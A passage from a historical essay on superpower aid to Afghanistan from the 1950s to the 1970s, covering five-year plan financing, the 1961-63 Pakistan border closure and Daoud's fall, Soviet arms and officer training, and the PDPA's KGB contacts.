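The clearest case of the government holding out for more aid came in 1961, when it postponed the start of the second five-year plan from September to March 1962 in the hope that the United States, West Germany and others would together match the Soviet commitment. The Soviet Union promised $330 million for the plan. West Germany pledged more than $60 million, and the United States did not come close to the Soviet figure. Hanifi had expected competition to lead the United States to match the Soviet offer, and was surprised that it had not.

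Since 1956 American policy had been to pay for a few visible projects without trying to match the size of Soviet aid, and Afghan ministers could not change that. They had more success in appealing to prestige, because American and Soviet roads met end to end and any lorry driver could compare them. Ambassador Byroade spoke of a second Korea, which is what a minister asking for a highway would have wanted him to believe, and his warnings got the highway built, though in instalments.

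### The five-year plans

Afghanistan drew up Soviet-style five-year development plans and relied on foreigners for much of the money. The CIA compared Soviet aid with the government's actual spending under the first three plans, in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Planned spending | Actual spending | Soviet aid promised | Soviet aid used | Soviet share of actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
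| First, 1956-61 | 350 | 236 | 250 | 94 | 40% |
| Second, 1962-67 | 556 | 528 | 330 | 297 | 56% |
| Third, 1967-72 | 493 | 309 | 119 | 112 | 36% |

Over the three plans the government spent $1,073 million, of which $503 million, or 47 per cent, was Soviet aid. The second plan was the high point, when total spending more than doubled and Soviet aid tripled. Money from all other sources, including Afghan taxes and Western aid, also rose from $142 million to $231 million.

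Afghanistan does not appear to have become less dependent under the third plan, although the Soviet share fell to 36 per cent. Spending fell by $219 million between the second plan and the third, and the drop in Soviet aid accounts for $185 million of that. Other funding fell too, so nobody had replaced the Soviet money.

The CIA analysts put total American commitments at $420 million by the middle of 1971, about 60 per cent of the $705 million that the Soviet Union had committed by the end of that year. They did not work out an American share for each plan. Food and other commodities made up $130 million of the American total. If the Afghan government had spent the remaining $290 million entirely under the three plans, it would have covered 27 per cent of their cost. The true share was probably lower because the Helmand loans came before the first plan, though sales of American wheat added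 some local currency. *Retrospective review of US assistance to Afghanistan* (Williams, 1988) puts total American aid from 1950 to 1979 at almost $600 million.

The two countries also spent their money differently, as the CIA's figures to 1971 show, again in millions of dollars.

| Purpose | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and multi-purpose projects | 110 | 120 |
| Transport | 110 | 260 |
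| Oil, gas and minerals | 10 | 195 |
| Food and other commodities | 130 | 75 |
| Education and technical assistance | 50 | 35 |
| Other | 10 | 20 |

According to an article in The American Conservative, Soviet aid theory held that poor countries lacked capital, suffered from past colonial exploitation and needed an independent industrial economy. In practice, nearly two-thirds of Soviet aid went to transport and to oil, gas and minerals. Roads to the Soviet border and natural gas for Soviet customers also benefited the Soviet Union. Afghan priorities mattered too, since transport took 49 per cent of spending from all sources under the first plan and 39 per cent under the second.

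Both superpowers also took part in Afghanistan's economic planning. American economists, including Robert Nathan and Arthur Paul, advised the government in Kabul, and American specialists helped with budgets and taxes. Small groups of Soviet advisers worked in the economic ministries, and officials from Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, later helped write the fourth plan.

### Rivals on the same site

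The Soviet Union and the United States both helped build Kabul's international airport, though they had not planned a joint project. Soviet engineers built the airport and its control tower. American firms designed and built most of the fire stations and the communications and navigation buildings, and American technicians installed the equipment that the Soviet tower needed to operate. The Afghan government had obtained each part from whoever would supply it.

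The highways also formed a ring that joined the country's largest cities, with a Soviet stretch of about 1,000 miles and an American stretch of about 500. According to Schubert, engineers from the two countries consulted each other about shared problems and studied each other's methods where the roads met. The American army engineers always wore civilian clothes to these meetings.

Diplomats got on well too. McMahon and colleagues quote Archer Blood, an American diplomat, as saying he had never served anywhere with such friendly relations with Soviet colleagues. John Steeves, the American ambassador from 1962 to 1966, counted his Soviet counterpart among his best friends in the country. All this suited the Afghan government, which had little to gain from a real quarrel between its two patrons on its soil. But it also suggests neither embassy felt much need to outbid the other by the mid-1960s.

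### What proved useful

The most worthwhile projects were arguably the roads, which cut journeys from days to hours, and the power stations, which gave the capital a steady supply of electricity. The teaching programmes are harder to judge by figures, but they trained Afghans to do work that foreigners had been doing, which few of the larger projects did.

Industry did less well. In 1970 Afghanistan had about thirty small or medium-sized factories, which produced less than 15 per cent of national output. Hanifi reports that private firms did far more than the state to meet the first plan's industrial targets. Ministers still wanted large state works. In 1969 a Soviet survey found that a steel mill would probably be unprofitable, but the government budgeted for one in its next plan anyway. On the lowest estimate, the Nangarhar project had reached less than a third of its intended area by the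 end of 1972.

Sources disagree on whether the aid made Afghans richer. Hurst's *Aiding Afghanistan* (2013), a history that draws on Russian sources, argues that Soviet aid made no lasting difference to Afghan poverty. In 1973 the CIA estimated that income per head was well under $100 a year, only slightly more than in the mid-1950s, and that four-fifths of the workforce still farmed. Its analysts did not believe a World Bank estimate that the economy had doubled, because farm output had hardly changed.

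Encyclopaedia Iranica is more favourable. It attributes economic growth of 4.5 per cent a year from 1970 until the 1978 coup to earlier investment in roads, schools and irrigation, which was beginning to produce results. Roads and dams do take years to produce benefits, so the CIA may have judged too early. But 1970 was a year of severe drought, and measuring from that low point makes growth look stronger than it was. Export prices also rose faster than import prices in those years, for reasons unrelated to aid. The war that followed makes it impossible to know whether the growth would have lasted.

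A more immediate weakness of the highways to Pakistan was that they were useful only while the border was open. The border closed again in September 1961, when work on the Kabul-Kandahar road had barely begun.

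## The second border closure and Daoud's fall, 1961-1963

For a few years after 1955 the quarrel over Pashtunistan was fairly quiet. Afghan and Pakistani leaders exchanged visits, and the CIA thought the Afghan government had begun to hope for a negotiated settlement. That hope faded after General Mohammad Ayub Khan took power in Pakistan in 1958. He brought the Pashtuns more firmly under central control and refused to discuss Afghan claims.

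### Fighting on the frontier

In 1960 the Afghan government circulated a map that placed Pashtunistan inside Afghanistan, and Ayub sent a formal protest. Naim held talks with him without result. Khrushchev then repeated his support for the Afghan position. According to Leake, Pakistan's foreign minister answered that the Afghan government might first find out what its own Pashtuns wanted.

That September a tribal war broke out in Bajaur, a district on Pakistan's side of the Durand Line. The Nawab of Dir, a neighbouring prince who leaned towards Afghanistan, was fighting the pro-Pakistani Khan of Khar. According to a State Department note, Daoud told Ambassador Byroade on 24 September that if Pakistani troops clashed with the tribes, Afghanistan would have to protect them. Afghan forces crossed the border and lost. Leake credits local tribesmen with the victory, while the Library of Congress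 says the Pakistani military routed the Afghan forces. Either way, some of the Pashtuns Daoud proposed to liberate had fought against his forces. Pakistan flew in frontier scouts and removed the Nawab.

Naim was at the United Nations in New York and apparently knew little of the plan. The American embassy reported in October that he had offered his resignation after a serious argument with his brother, and that the king had refused it. Eisenhower had discussed the dispute with Naim in New York, and the American ambassadors in Kabul and Karachi had sent him reports on it. The State Department's *Memorandum From the Secretary of State to the President* advised telling the Afghans, if they asked, that these reports were "still under consideration".

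In May 1961 regular Afghan and Pakistani troops clashed on the border, where Ayub now had nearly 20,000 men. History of Pashtuns' *Afghanistan incursions into Bajaur 1960* (2014), a blog post drawing on three published histories, says that Pakistan used American-supplied Sabre jets that year and paraded captured Afghan soldiers before foreign journalists.

### Who closed the border

In late August 1961 Pakistan closed its consulates and trade agencies in Afghanistan and told the Afghans to close theirs in Peshawar and Quetta. It alleged that the Afghan trading posts were also spy centres, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Shah as Mediator*. The Afghan government replied that it would regard diplomatic relations as over unless Pakistan reconsidered within a week.

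On 31 August the United States offered to mediate. Ayub told the American ambassador in Karachi that he would not reopen the consulates but did not want to break relations, close the border or interrupt transit. The State Department told Byroade to take this message to the king while Daoud was away, and to warn him that a break with Pakistan could end in Afghanistan's "eventual absorption" by the Soviet bloc. Byroade thought asking the Afghans to postpone their deadline would look like a demand for a one-sided concession. He got permission to approach Naim instead, but the deadline passed on 6 September and both embassies closed.

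The American documents show that both governments were responsible for the break in relations and trade. Pakistan started the crisis by closing the offices, and it also shut the border to the nomads who spent their winters on its side. But the Afghan government broke off relations, and the blockade was largely its own doing because it refused to let goods through until the offices reopened. Later accounts often blame Pakistan alone. Kurlander writes that it cut off diplomatic and trade ties, and AVIM, a Turkish research centre, says it severed relations in August.

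Naim explained in March 1962 that his government regarded the offices as a symbol of its transit rights, which "must be immune from political considerations". If Afghanistan accepted transit as a favour from Ayub, he could withdraw it whenever he liked. The trade agents also supervised and documented Afghan goods as they crossed Pakistan, although Ayub said this was unnecessary.

In *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State*, written that September, Talbot thought Ayub believed the Afghans would "come to heel" if he treated them roughly. Ayub also knew that the United States wanted to keep "certain facilities" in Pakistan, so he had little to fear from American displeasure. Talbot added that many Afghans suspected the Americans of conniving with Pakistan but still hoped for more American aid.

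### What the closure cost

Traffic stopped just as the grapes and pomegranates were ready to go to India. The Soviet Union offered to buy the crop and flew much of it out, which the Library of Congress calls "a valuable public relations gesture". Ariana carried the rest to India in 1961 and 1962.

Goods for American aid projects, about 25,000 tons by Leake's account, piled up in Pakistan. They included equipment for the Kabul-Kandahar road. In Peshawar, 8,000 tonnes of American wheat rotted in warehouses. Work on the new university buildings slowed.

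The damage to the government's finances is harder to measure. History of Pashtuns says that the government lost its customs duties, which had supplied some 40 per cent of revenue, and cut ministry budgets by 20 per cent. It cannot have lost all of the duties, because Afghanistan imported slightly more in 1962 than in 1960. But much of what it imported was machinery for Soviet projects, which probably brought in little duty. Imports from outside the Soviet bloc fell from $52 million in 1961 to less than $33 million in 1962. Prices rose, and the government ran down its foreign exchange.

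The CIA compiled these trade figures, in millions of dollars, from the records of Afghanistan's trading partners.

| Year | Exports | Exports to Soviet bloc | Imports | Imports from Soviet bloc | Bloc share of all trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 57.6 | 15.8 | 55.3 | 18.2 | 30% |
| 1960 | 84.9 | 19.7 | 85.2 | 45.1 | 38% |
| 1961 | 68.0 | 21.4 | 108.4 | 56.2 | 44% |
| 1962 | 76.0 | 25.4 | 86.9 | 54.4 | 49% |

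The Soviet bloc's share of Afghan trade was rising before the border closure, mainly because machinery supplied as aid counted as imports. Between 1960 and 1962, trade with the bloc grew by $15 million while trade with all other countries fell by $22 million, so the closure raised the bloc's share more by cutting off other trade than by adding trade with the bloc. Bad weather also hurt exports in these years, and the bloc figure for 1962 includes an estimate of goods supplied as Soviet grants.

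### Kennedy's mediators

In October 1961 President Kennedy sent Livingston Merchant, his ambassador to Canada, to look for a compromise. Merchant found neither side willing to make concessions. He concluded that it was best to leave the matter alone, since pressing Ayub further would only alienate an important ally.

American officials then tried to rescue their own supplies. In early January 1962 Byroade and Naim argued for an hour over a diplomatic note about moving the stranded goods. The Americans were willing to send later shipments through Iran, but only as far as was practical and affordable. Naim accepted the substance of this, according to a State Department telegram, but objected to having it in writing because Pakistan could present it as an American threat to cut aid. He also rejected Byroade's offer to put the condition in a secret minute.

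They must have found a way around the problem, because the border opened for about eight weeks in February and March. About 26,000 tons of American aid goods crossed, roughly the amount that had been stuck. Steeves, by then the American ambassador, calculated that current projects would need up to 225,000 tons more and asked for an extension. On 28 March Naim told him that the border would close again the next evening, and that the Afghan government would lift its restrictions only when Pakistan agreed to restore the consulates and trade agencies.

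Pakistan had accepted an American compromise under which Afghan trade agents would work from Karachi and travel to the border when necessary, but Naim said this was not enough. Steeves then recommended pressing Pakistan to allow the consulates, which he called a "relatively harmless concession". According to a State Department summary of their telegram, his colleagues in Karachi answered that Pakistan would see this as a surrender to Afghan intransigence.

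Kennedy took up the problem himself when Ayub visited him in Newport, Rhode Island, that September. According to the State Department's record of their talk, he proposed that the United States help extend Pakistan's railways a short way into Afghanistan, so that sealed wagons could cross without anyone handling the goods. Afghan trade agencies would reopen only until the lines were finished, and small consulates would then replace them.

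Ayub thought a railway beyond the Khyber would be ruinously expensive. He said the tribal country had been much calmer since the Afghan officials left, and that one earlier clash had killed 700 people. Kennedy replied that the United States kept communist consuls in New York under control. Ayub eventually and reluctantly offered to consider Afghan "tentacles" near the two border crossings, though not in Peshawar. He told Kennedy that he expected to face Soviet or Soviet-controlled forces on the Afghan border one day, whatever Pakistan did.

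### The intelligence estimate of March 1962

While the border was briefly open, American intelligence agencies agreed on a forecast for the next few years, *Afghanistan's International Position* (National Intelligence Estimate 37-62, 7 March 1962). It described the Soviet Union as "virtually assured of having the dominant foreign influence on Afghanistan's future". The Soviet Union supplied nearly all the country's petrol and most of its new weapons. But the analysts had found no evidence of Soviet subversion and saw little reason to expect an early attempt to "cash in". They thought Afghanistan would remain much as it was for a considerable time.

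The judgement about Soviet restraint proved the most accurate. The Soviet army did not enter Afghanistan until December 1979, and nothing in the 1960s suggests that Moscow was looking for an excuse to invade. Rakove argues in his CISAC interview that Soviet leaders cared more about a quiet southern border than about having communists in power in Kabul. The analysts also warned that Soviet training of Afghan officers was "almost certain" to affect the country's internal politics in time, as it did in 1978.

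Their reading of Daoud's position was much less accurate. They considered his government more stable than it had been in the mid-1950s and expected no fundamental change in its aims. They also thought new arrangements with Iran and the Soviet Union had reduced Pakistan's leverage. A year later Daoud was out of office, largely because of the closure. They had written that a weaker successor might speed up the drift towards the Soviet Union, but the next government moved quickly to correct that drift.

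The prediction of Soviet dominance is hard to judge. In a new estimate in January 1964, the same agencies expected the Soviet Union to remain Afghanistan's main trading partner and source of aid, but probably without gaining "decisive political influence". They also revised their figures, putting the bloc's share of trade slightly below half in 1962, whereas the earlier estimate had put it above half. The second forecast was more accurate for the 1960s, but the first was closer over the longer run because the dependence on Soviet weapons it described outlasted Daoud's government.

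### Why Daoud resigned

By early 1963 neither Daoud nor Ayub would give way. In March the king asked Daoud to resign, saying that Daoud's Pashtunistan policy was ruining the economy. Daoud agreed, and Naim left his post as foreign minister at the same time.

The 1964 estimate adds domestic reasons for Daoud's fall. Daoud had come to behave as if he ruled in his own right and not on behalf of the royal family, which annoyed his relatives. His secret police and arbitrary arrests had alienated educated Afghans. The family had decided to give the growing middle class a larger share in government, and Daoud proposed to do this through a single party under his own leadership. The king refused, and the CIA thought this argument triggered the resignation. The two explanations are compatible, since the closure had already persuaded the king that no agreement with Pakistan was possible while Daoud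 remained.

It is less clear whether Daoud could have stayed. The Library of Congress says that he controlled the armed forces and "almost certainly had the power to resist". The CIA was fairly confident that the army was loyal to the king. Daoud may have thought the same, or he may have put the family first, as its members usually did.

The 1955 closure had strengthened Daoud, but it ended within months. This one lasted nearly twenty-one months, apart from the eight weeks of traffic, and Soviet help did not make up for the losses. Ayub had been right, at least in the short run, that pressure would work, whereas American officials had expected it to push Afghanistan further into the Soviet bloc.

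Fair, reviewing Rakove's history *Days of Opportunity* (2023), credits the Kennedy administration's "deft local and regional diplomacy" with helping to bring about Daoud's fall and the border's reopening. American warnings may have helped to convince the king. But Merchant's mission had failed, Kennedy's railway plan was never the basis of a settlement, and the CIA's explanation of the resignation does not mention American diplomacy.

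### The agreement in Tehran

The new prime minister, Mohammad Yusuf, was a German-educated former minister of mines and industries, and the first head of government in thirty years from outside the royal family. He toned down the propaganda aimed at Pakistan's tribes. Ayub was ready to be accommodating because he was now in a bitter dispute with India and believed he had achieved his aim of bringing Daoud down.

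The Shah of Iran had been mediating since July 1962, when he flew between Kabul and Rawalpindi. On 24 May 1963 delegations led by Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's foreign minister, and Sayed Qasim Rishtya, the Afghan minister of information, began talks in Tehran. They signed an agreement on 28 May, according to Dawn's *Ties with Kabul resumed* (2013), a reprint of the newspaper's original report. The agreement restored diplomatic relations, and the two governments agreed to reopen the border. AVIM dates the agreement to March, probably confusing it with Daoud's resignation.

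The Afghan government did not give up the Pashtunistan cause. Indian officials observed that it had separated the economic question from the political one, which Naim had said he wanted all along. Now that Yusuf's government had stopped stirring up the tribes, Pakistan had less reason to link the two. When Pakistan and India went to war in 1965, the Afghan government made no trouble on the frontier.

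The royal family could reverse a failing policy in less than three months because the king had the army's loyalty and could replace his prime minister without a fight. Pakistan was willing to settle, and American aid was still on offer. The Soviet government did not try to stop him. The CIA believed that Moscow saw open pressure or subversion as self-defeating.

After the change of prime minister, Afghanistan still owed debts to the Soviet bloc, and the CIA expected its exports there to keep rising to repay them. Almost all its military aid also still came from the bloc, though by January 1964 Yusuf's government was telling Western officials that it would like the West to train more of its officers.

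## Soviet arms and the training of Afghan officers, 1956-1978

The Afghan army already depended on the Soviet Union for almost everything when Yusuf's government asked for more Western training for its officers. In January 1964 the CIA and other US intelligence agencies described the armed forces as almost entirely Soviet-equipped and largely Soviet-trained. The Afghan government could set one superpower's offer against the other's for roads, dams and schools, but it had only one large arms supplier because the United States had refused to become another.

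### What the 1956 agreement was worth

The Soviet Union and Afghanistan signed their first arms agreement in 1956. Khristoforov dates it to August and values it at $32.4 million, while a CIA memorandum of January 1973 dates it to early 1956 and values it at $100 million.

These figures are probably for the same deal at different prices. The Soviet Union took 75 per cent off the list price of almost everything it sold to the Afghan army. Afghanistan had 15 to 25 years to pay the rest, at 2 per cent interest, and no other major buyer of Soviet arms got such good terms. If the list price was $100 million, Afghanistan would have owed $25 million after the full discount. A debt of $32.4 million implies a discount of about two-thirds. American intelligence reported a similar discount in 1962, when it valued the equipment delivered by then at about $115 million and the credit price at $40 million.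 Two years later the same agencies put military aid at only $27 million after discounts, including $7 million from Czechoslovakia.

Khristoforov's figure therefore falls within the range of American estimates of what Afghanistan had to pay. But it is less reliable than its precision implies, because the only source he cites for the passage is a popular history on a website.

By the end of 1972 the Soviet Union had delivered about $300 million worth of equipment at list price, a quarter of which is $75 million. Afghanistan had already repaid around $50 million and was paying about $4 million a year, less than half of what it spent on Soviet civilian technicians.

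Such low prices made it hard to change suppliers. Similar weapons bought at full price from a Western government would have cost about four times as much, and the army would also have had to retrain its crews and re-equip its workshops.

### Tanks, aircraft and advisers

The first shipments arrived in October 1956. Khristoforov, relying on the same website, lists eleven MiG-17 fighters, two helicopters and small arms. Another thirteen fighters, two light bombers and 25 tanks followed in 1957, and much larger deliveries came between 1961 and 1963. Soviet engineers also helped to build military airfields at Bagram, Kabul, Mazar-i-Sharif and Shindand.

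By the end of 1972, according to the CIA memorandum, the army had received 487 tanks and about 1,750 artillery pieces, and the air force 190 jet fighters and 35 light bombers. The Soviet Union had also supplied surface-to-air missiles. Czechoslovakia was the only other communist country to provide military aid, with about $20 million in credits for weapons and small repair works.

Two new agreements in 1971, worth $40 million and $67 million, covered more than a hundred tanks, armoured personnel carriers, anti-tank missiles and armed helicopters. In 1975 Afghanistan signed its largest order yet, for $125 million, partly to reorganise its armoured divisions. According to American figures in NATO's *Communist Aid to Less Developed Countries in 1975* (1976), Soviet arms agreements with Afghanistan since 1955 totalled $615 million, of which the Soviet Union had delivered $450 million worth.

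Daoud had wanted a better army mainly for use at home, and in that respect he succeeded. American intelligence judged in 1962 that the army was "for the first time a formidable inhibition to tribal revolt". By 1964 the government no longer had to play one tribe off against another to stay in power. But the CIA doubted in 1973 that the armed forces could do more than keep internal order. Field training had never been adequate, and the analysts thought Afghan troops probably could not handle their more advanced weapons in battle.

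The first Soviet military specialists arrived in early 1957 to teach Afghans how to use the new equipment. Others advised Afghan staffs. Their number rose and fell with the flow of arms, from a peak of about 525 in 1967 to 200 in 1972. NATO's figures, which include any East Europeans, show 425 in 1974 and 350 in 1975.

### Counting the men sent abroad

Training abroad is harder to measure than equipment, and the estimates conflict.

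| Source | Period | Trained in the Soviet Union | Trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khristoforov | 1956-57 | about 3,000 | not given |
| CIA, 1964 | up to January 1964 | "several hundred", including Eastern Europe | not given |
| CIA, 1973 | up to the end of 1972 | more than 2,200 | about 300 in the United States since 1958 |
| NATO, 1976 | 1955-75 | at least 3,305 | at least 250 in Eastern Europe |

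Khristoforov's figure of 3,000 is very unlikely for those two years. By his own list, the Soviet Union had delivered only 26 combat aircraft and 25 tanks by the end of 1957, and the first instructors had only just reached Kabul. The figure comes from the same website as his delivery lists, although the rest of his article draws heavily on archives. It is probably a total for a much longer period, given the wrong dates. NATO counted 300 men leaving for the Soviet Union in 1975, so the total must have passed 3,000 at about the end of 1974.

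The American figures are consistent with each other and suggest that training sped up. Unless analysts had meanwhile revised their estimates for earlier years, about 130 men a year went to the Soviet Union up to 1972 and about 370 a year from 1973 to 1975, so about a third of all who had gone by 1975 left in those last three years. By 1972, about seven Afghans had trained in the Soviet Union for every one trained in the United States.

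### From weapons to influence

The Soviet Union's most direct leverage was the supply of parts. Soviet tanks needed Soviet ammunition, tracks and engines, and the CIA judged that the Afghans could not maintain their equipment without Soviet help. The Soviet government could have grounded the air force and, in time, halted the tanks by withholding parts.

In 1975, during a dispute over debts, the Soviet Union withheld spare parts and other essential items from Egypt. Egypt looked for other suppliers and cancelled its friendship treaty with the Soviet Union early in 1976. Afghanistan would have found it much harder to do without Soviet supplies, since it was poorer and had no other likely supplier. But the CIA wrote in 1973 that the Afghan government had never changed its basic foreign or domestic policies, so the Soviet Union seems to have gained little direct control over the government from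 its hold on the army's supplies.

Soviet influence on individual officers was less visible. Men who trained in the Soviet Union made friends and professional contacts there, and they had to learn Russian, which also let them read Soviet manuals and talk to Soviet advisers when they came home. In Soviet Central Asia they could see factories, schools and cities with paved streets among peoples who shared languages with many Afghans. Soviet hosts took care with visitors at every level. When Zahir Shah toured the country in 1957, they showed him a film about the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Khristoforov cites a security-service file in which Soviet officials noted that it had deeply impressed him.

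Afghans needed Soviet training to use Soviet equipment, especially the pilots, tank officers and technicians, who served in the units best able to seize Kabul. An army strong enough to deter the tribes could also overthrow the government, and its most powerful units had the closest ties to the Soviet Union.

Some of these officers had reasons to resent conditions at home. Many came from modest provincial families, while good connections helped other men get the best commands. Superiors also tended to suspect anyone who came back from the Soviet Union of communism. A captain who had studied abroad for years could find himself poorly paid and passed over for promotion. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and it does not show whether Soviet-trained officers were promoted less often than others.

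Soviet advisers seem to have had less effect than one might expect from their numbers. The CIA's *The Afghan Army* (1985) states that until 1978 the Soviets lacked the influence to impose their ideas about training and operations on Afghan officers. If they could not decide how a battalion trained, they are unlikely to have controlled its officers' politics. In 1964 American intelligence saw no sign that Soviet training had weakened the army's loyalty, though it thought this might change.

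### A party without legal standing

Marxist study circles had formed in Kabul by the early 1960s, and one may have dated to 1956. Some included army officers, according to Thomas Ruttig of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation. On 1 January 1965, 27 people, most of them from these circles, met in Kabul and founded the People's Democratic Party of Afghanistan (PDPA). They chose Nur Muhammad Taraki, a writer, as leader and Babrak Karmal, a former student activist, as his deputy.

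The PDPA's programme of 1966 avoided the words "Marxist" and "communist" and called for a "national democratic government" of workers, peasants and patriotic businessmen. This followed standard Soviet doctrine, which held that poor countries had to pass through such a stage before becoming socialist. Taraki was franker at the founding congress, where he praised the Russian revolution and described the PDPA as the party of the working class. Afghanistan had hardly any industrial workers, and the party recruited mainly among students, teachers, officials and officers.

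The 1964 constitution allowed political parties, but the king never signed the law that would have legalised them. The PDPA therefore called itself a "current" in public. Ruttig argues that this deadlock pushed politics towards violence. Moderate groups gave up, while Marxists and Islamists went underground and began recruiting in the armed forces.

The PDPA split in 1967. Taraki's supporters became known as Khalq ("the people" or "the masses") and Karmal's as Parcham ("the banner"), after their newspapers. Most Khalq members were Pashtuns. Parcham had a reputation as the less Pashtun faction, although its best-known leaders were Pashtuns too. Karmal preferred more flexible tactics, while Taraki insisted on his own line. Soviet intelligence officers in Kabul thought the quarrel was mainly a contest for the leadership and for Soviet recognition, and had little to do with ideology. In 1968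 a third group broke away under Taher Badakhshi, who cared more about the grievances of non-Pashtun peoples than about class.

### The party's officers

Each faction recruited its own network of officers. Parcham's military allies helped Daoud overthrow the king in July 1973. Khalq was much weaker in the army then, and Taraki complained that he had only a group of sympathetic young officers. Over the next five years his close associate Hafizullah Amin built up Khalq's network, mainly among Pashtuns.

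Nobody has a reliable count of these officers, because the party hid its membership. It had no more than 300 members when it was founded and a few thousand by April 1978, mostly in Kabul and in the armed forces. Ruttig reports that 30 per cent of members were in the armed forces in December 1979. If the share was the same in April 1978, that would be around a thousand men. This estimate may be too high, because the party sent 1,500 political instructors into the forces after it took power.

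*The Afghanistan Armed Forces* gives two estimates of the army's strength in April 1978, 100,000 and 145,000 men, so even a thousand party members would have made up 1 per cent at most. The great majority of those who had trained in the Soviet Union may never have joined the party, since at least 3,300 had gone there by 1975. But a coup in Kabul required only a few officers in the right tank and air force units, as long as most of the others did not resist.

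### The KGB's contacts with Taraki and Karmal

The most detailed claims about Soviet control come from Vasiliy Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected to Britain in 1992. In *The KGB in Afghanistan*, Mitrokhin (2002) writes that Taraki became an agent in 1951 under the code name "Nur" and that Karmal was another agent, "Marid". By his account, Taraki met KGB officers in their cars and homes, passed on information about the army and the government, and helped them recruit other agents. In February 1967 Taraki telephoned the Chinese embassy to protest against Chinese policy, and sent it letters written with his left hand to disguise his handwriting.

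The Soviet Communist Party paid for some of this. Taraki received 50,000 afghanis for the 1965 election campaign, another 50,000 in 1974 and about 60,000 in the first half of 1977. Fifty thousand afghanis was worth about $1,000. These payments could keep Taraki's small party and its newspaper going, but they were tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars the Soviet Union was spending on the government his party wanted to replace.

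Mitrokhin's account has obvious weaknesses. He wrote it from notes on KGB files and then destroyed the notes, and he admitted that he worked in a hurry and let his anger show. His editors, Christian Ostermann and Odd Arne Westad, accept that the Afghan leaders worked with the KGB but think he was wrong to treat them more as Soviet agents than as Afghan communists.

Azhar (2009), a PDPA member whom Mitrokhin named as an agent, denied the charge in *On "KGB in Afghanistan"* and pointed out that an intelligence officer could give a code name to anyone he talked to without their knowledge. He also said that rival Soviet agencies had reason to exaggerate their contacts. Azhar was defending his own reputation, but his point is sound, because a KGB file records what officers told their superiors. He acknowledged that PDPA members trusted the Soviets more than other foreigners and spoke to them more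 openly, so an officer could have learned a great deal without recruiting anyone.

The evidence on Taraki and Karmal is better. A Soviet Communist Party report of June 1974, in the Bukovsky Archive, states that both maintained unofficial contact with the party's Central Committee through the KGB's station chief in Kabul. An insider's account in Time's *The Soviets* describes Karmal as a longtime KGB agent who would accept advice, but says the KGB considered Taraki a disastrous choice of leader who was open to influence from his cronies but not from the KGB. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Taraki had been an obedient agent since 1951. The contacts are fairly certain, but they did not give the KGB reliable control over him.

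### Whose idea was it to recruit officers?

Some of Mitrokhin's evidence suggests that Moscow directed the party closely. After the 1973 coup, the KGB told Taraki to move loyal supporters into leading posts in the new state. In October 1974, KGB headquarters ordered its officers in Kabul to tell both party leaders, as friendly advice, to do nothing risky without Soviet agreement. In 1977, on Soviet instructions, the party chose a secret substitute for every member of its Central Committee in case the police arrested them.

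But in Mitrokhin's account, much of the Soviet advice was meant to hold the party back. When Badakhshi proposed an armed rising in the north, Soviet officials called it premature. In December 1966 they told the KGB to steer Taraki towards a "moderate liberal-democratic course" and legal work with students and trade unions. In August 1968 Taraki learned that Soviet officials would not invite the PDPA to a conference of communist parties in Moscow. He was hurt, and said that everyone in Afghanistan called him a communist but Moscow did not consider him one. In 1970 he wrote to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, asking him to stop supplying the Afghan government with sugar and petrol on credit. The Soviet Union went on aiding the government. Afghanistan was already a friendly neighbour, and a failed communist plot could have ended that friendship.

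Taraki complained in July 1973 that the Soviets had "forbidden Khalq members from serving in the army" five or six years earlier. Without that ban, he said, most of the officers in Daoud's coup would have belonged to Khalq. He was excusing his faction's weakness and may have exaggerated, but the KGB officers he was talking to would have known if he had invented the ban. When PDPA officers staged a coup in April 1978, two men whom Mitrokhin identifies as agents warned the KGB in advance, and its headquarters suspected that Israeli intelligence was provoking them into a trap.

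The Afghan causes are also easier to see among the Islamists, who had no Soviet patron. They recruited in the army in the same years and for much the same reason, since the king had left them no legal way to compete for power. Study abroad did not determine anyone's politics. Amin had studied at Teachers College in New York, and Azhar had taken a police course in Washington.

The Soviet Union therefore seems to have trained many of the officers the party later recruited, and to have helped the party survive, without planning a communist takeover of the army. This conclusion is firmer for the 1960s than for the years after 1973, when the KGB was encouraging the party to place people inside the state. Mitrokhin also used only KGB files, so recruitment by Soviet military intelligence, a separate service, might not appear in them. The clearest Soviet contribution came in 1977, when pressure from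 Moscow and Indian communists reunited Khalq and Parcham. The two factions still distrusted each other, but their officers now belonged to the same party.

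## The rivalry fades, 1963-1973

Soviet weapons and instructors kept arriving in the 1960s, but economic aid from both superpowers began to shrink soon after Daoud left office. Zahir Shah had hoped American aid would grow. In Washington in September 1963, he told President Kennedy privately that he was afraid of falling completely under Soviet domination. Rostow (1967) recounted this conversation in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* and thought most Afghan leaders felt the same way.

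### Less aid, larger repayments

The Afghan government drew an average of nearly $67 million a year from its Soviet credits under the second five-year plan. It drew more than $80 million in 1964, but the amount fell to $12 million in 1971 and $11 million in 1972, according to the CIA's memorandum of January 1973.

The rivalry faded partly because Soviet engineers had finished the largest works, such as the Salang tunnel, and Soviet priorities had changed. Pekáček (2015) argues in the master's thesis *Cold War and Afghanistan in the 1970s* that Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues, who replaced Khrushchev in October 1964, were preoccupied with China and disappointed with their clients in poor countries. They also worried about whether Afghanistan could repay its loans.

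The Afghan government could not spend all the aid the Soviet Union offered because it lacked trained staff and skilled workers, and its administration was inefficient. At the end of 1972, about $200 million of Soviet credit was unused, though the Soviet Union had promised $121 million of that only that year. These problems partly explain the low spending, but the Soviet Union had also promised only about a third as much for the third plan as for the second.

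Meanwhile, repayments were rising. The first instalments on the 1956 credit fell due around the time new spending peaked. The effect shows in the figures for Afghan trade with the Soviet Union, in millions of dollars, which the CIA took from Soviet statistics.

| Year | Imports from the Soviet Union | Exports to the Soviet Union | Excess of imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 47 | 23 | 24 |
| 1966 | 73 | 19 | 54 |
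| 1968 | 40 | 31 | 9 |
| 1970 | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| 1971 | 50 | 38 | 12 |

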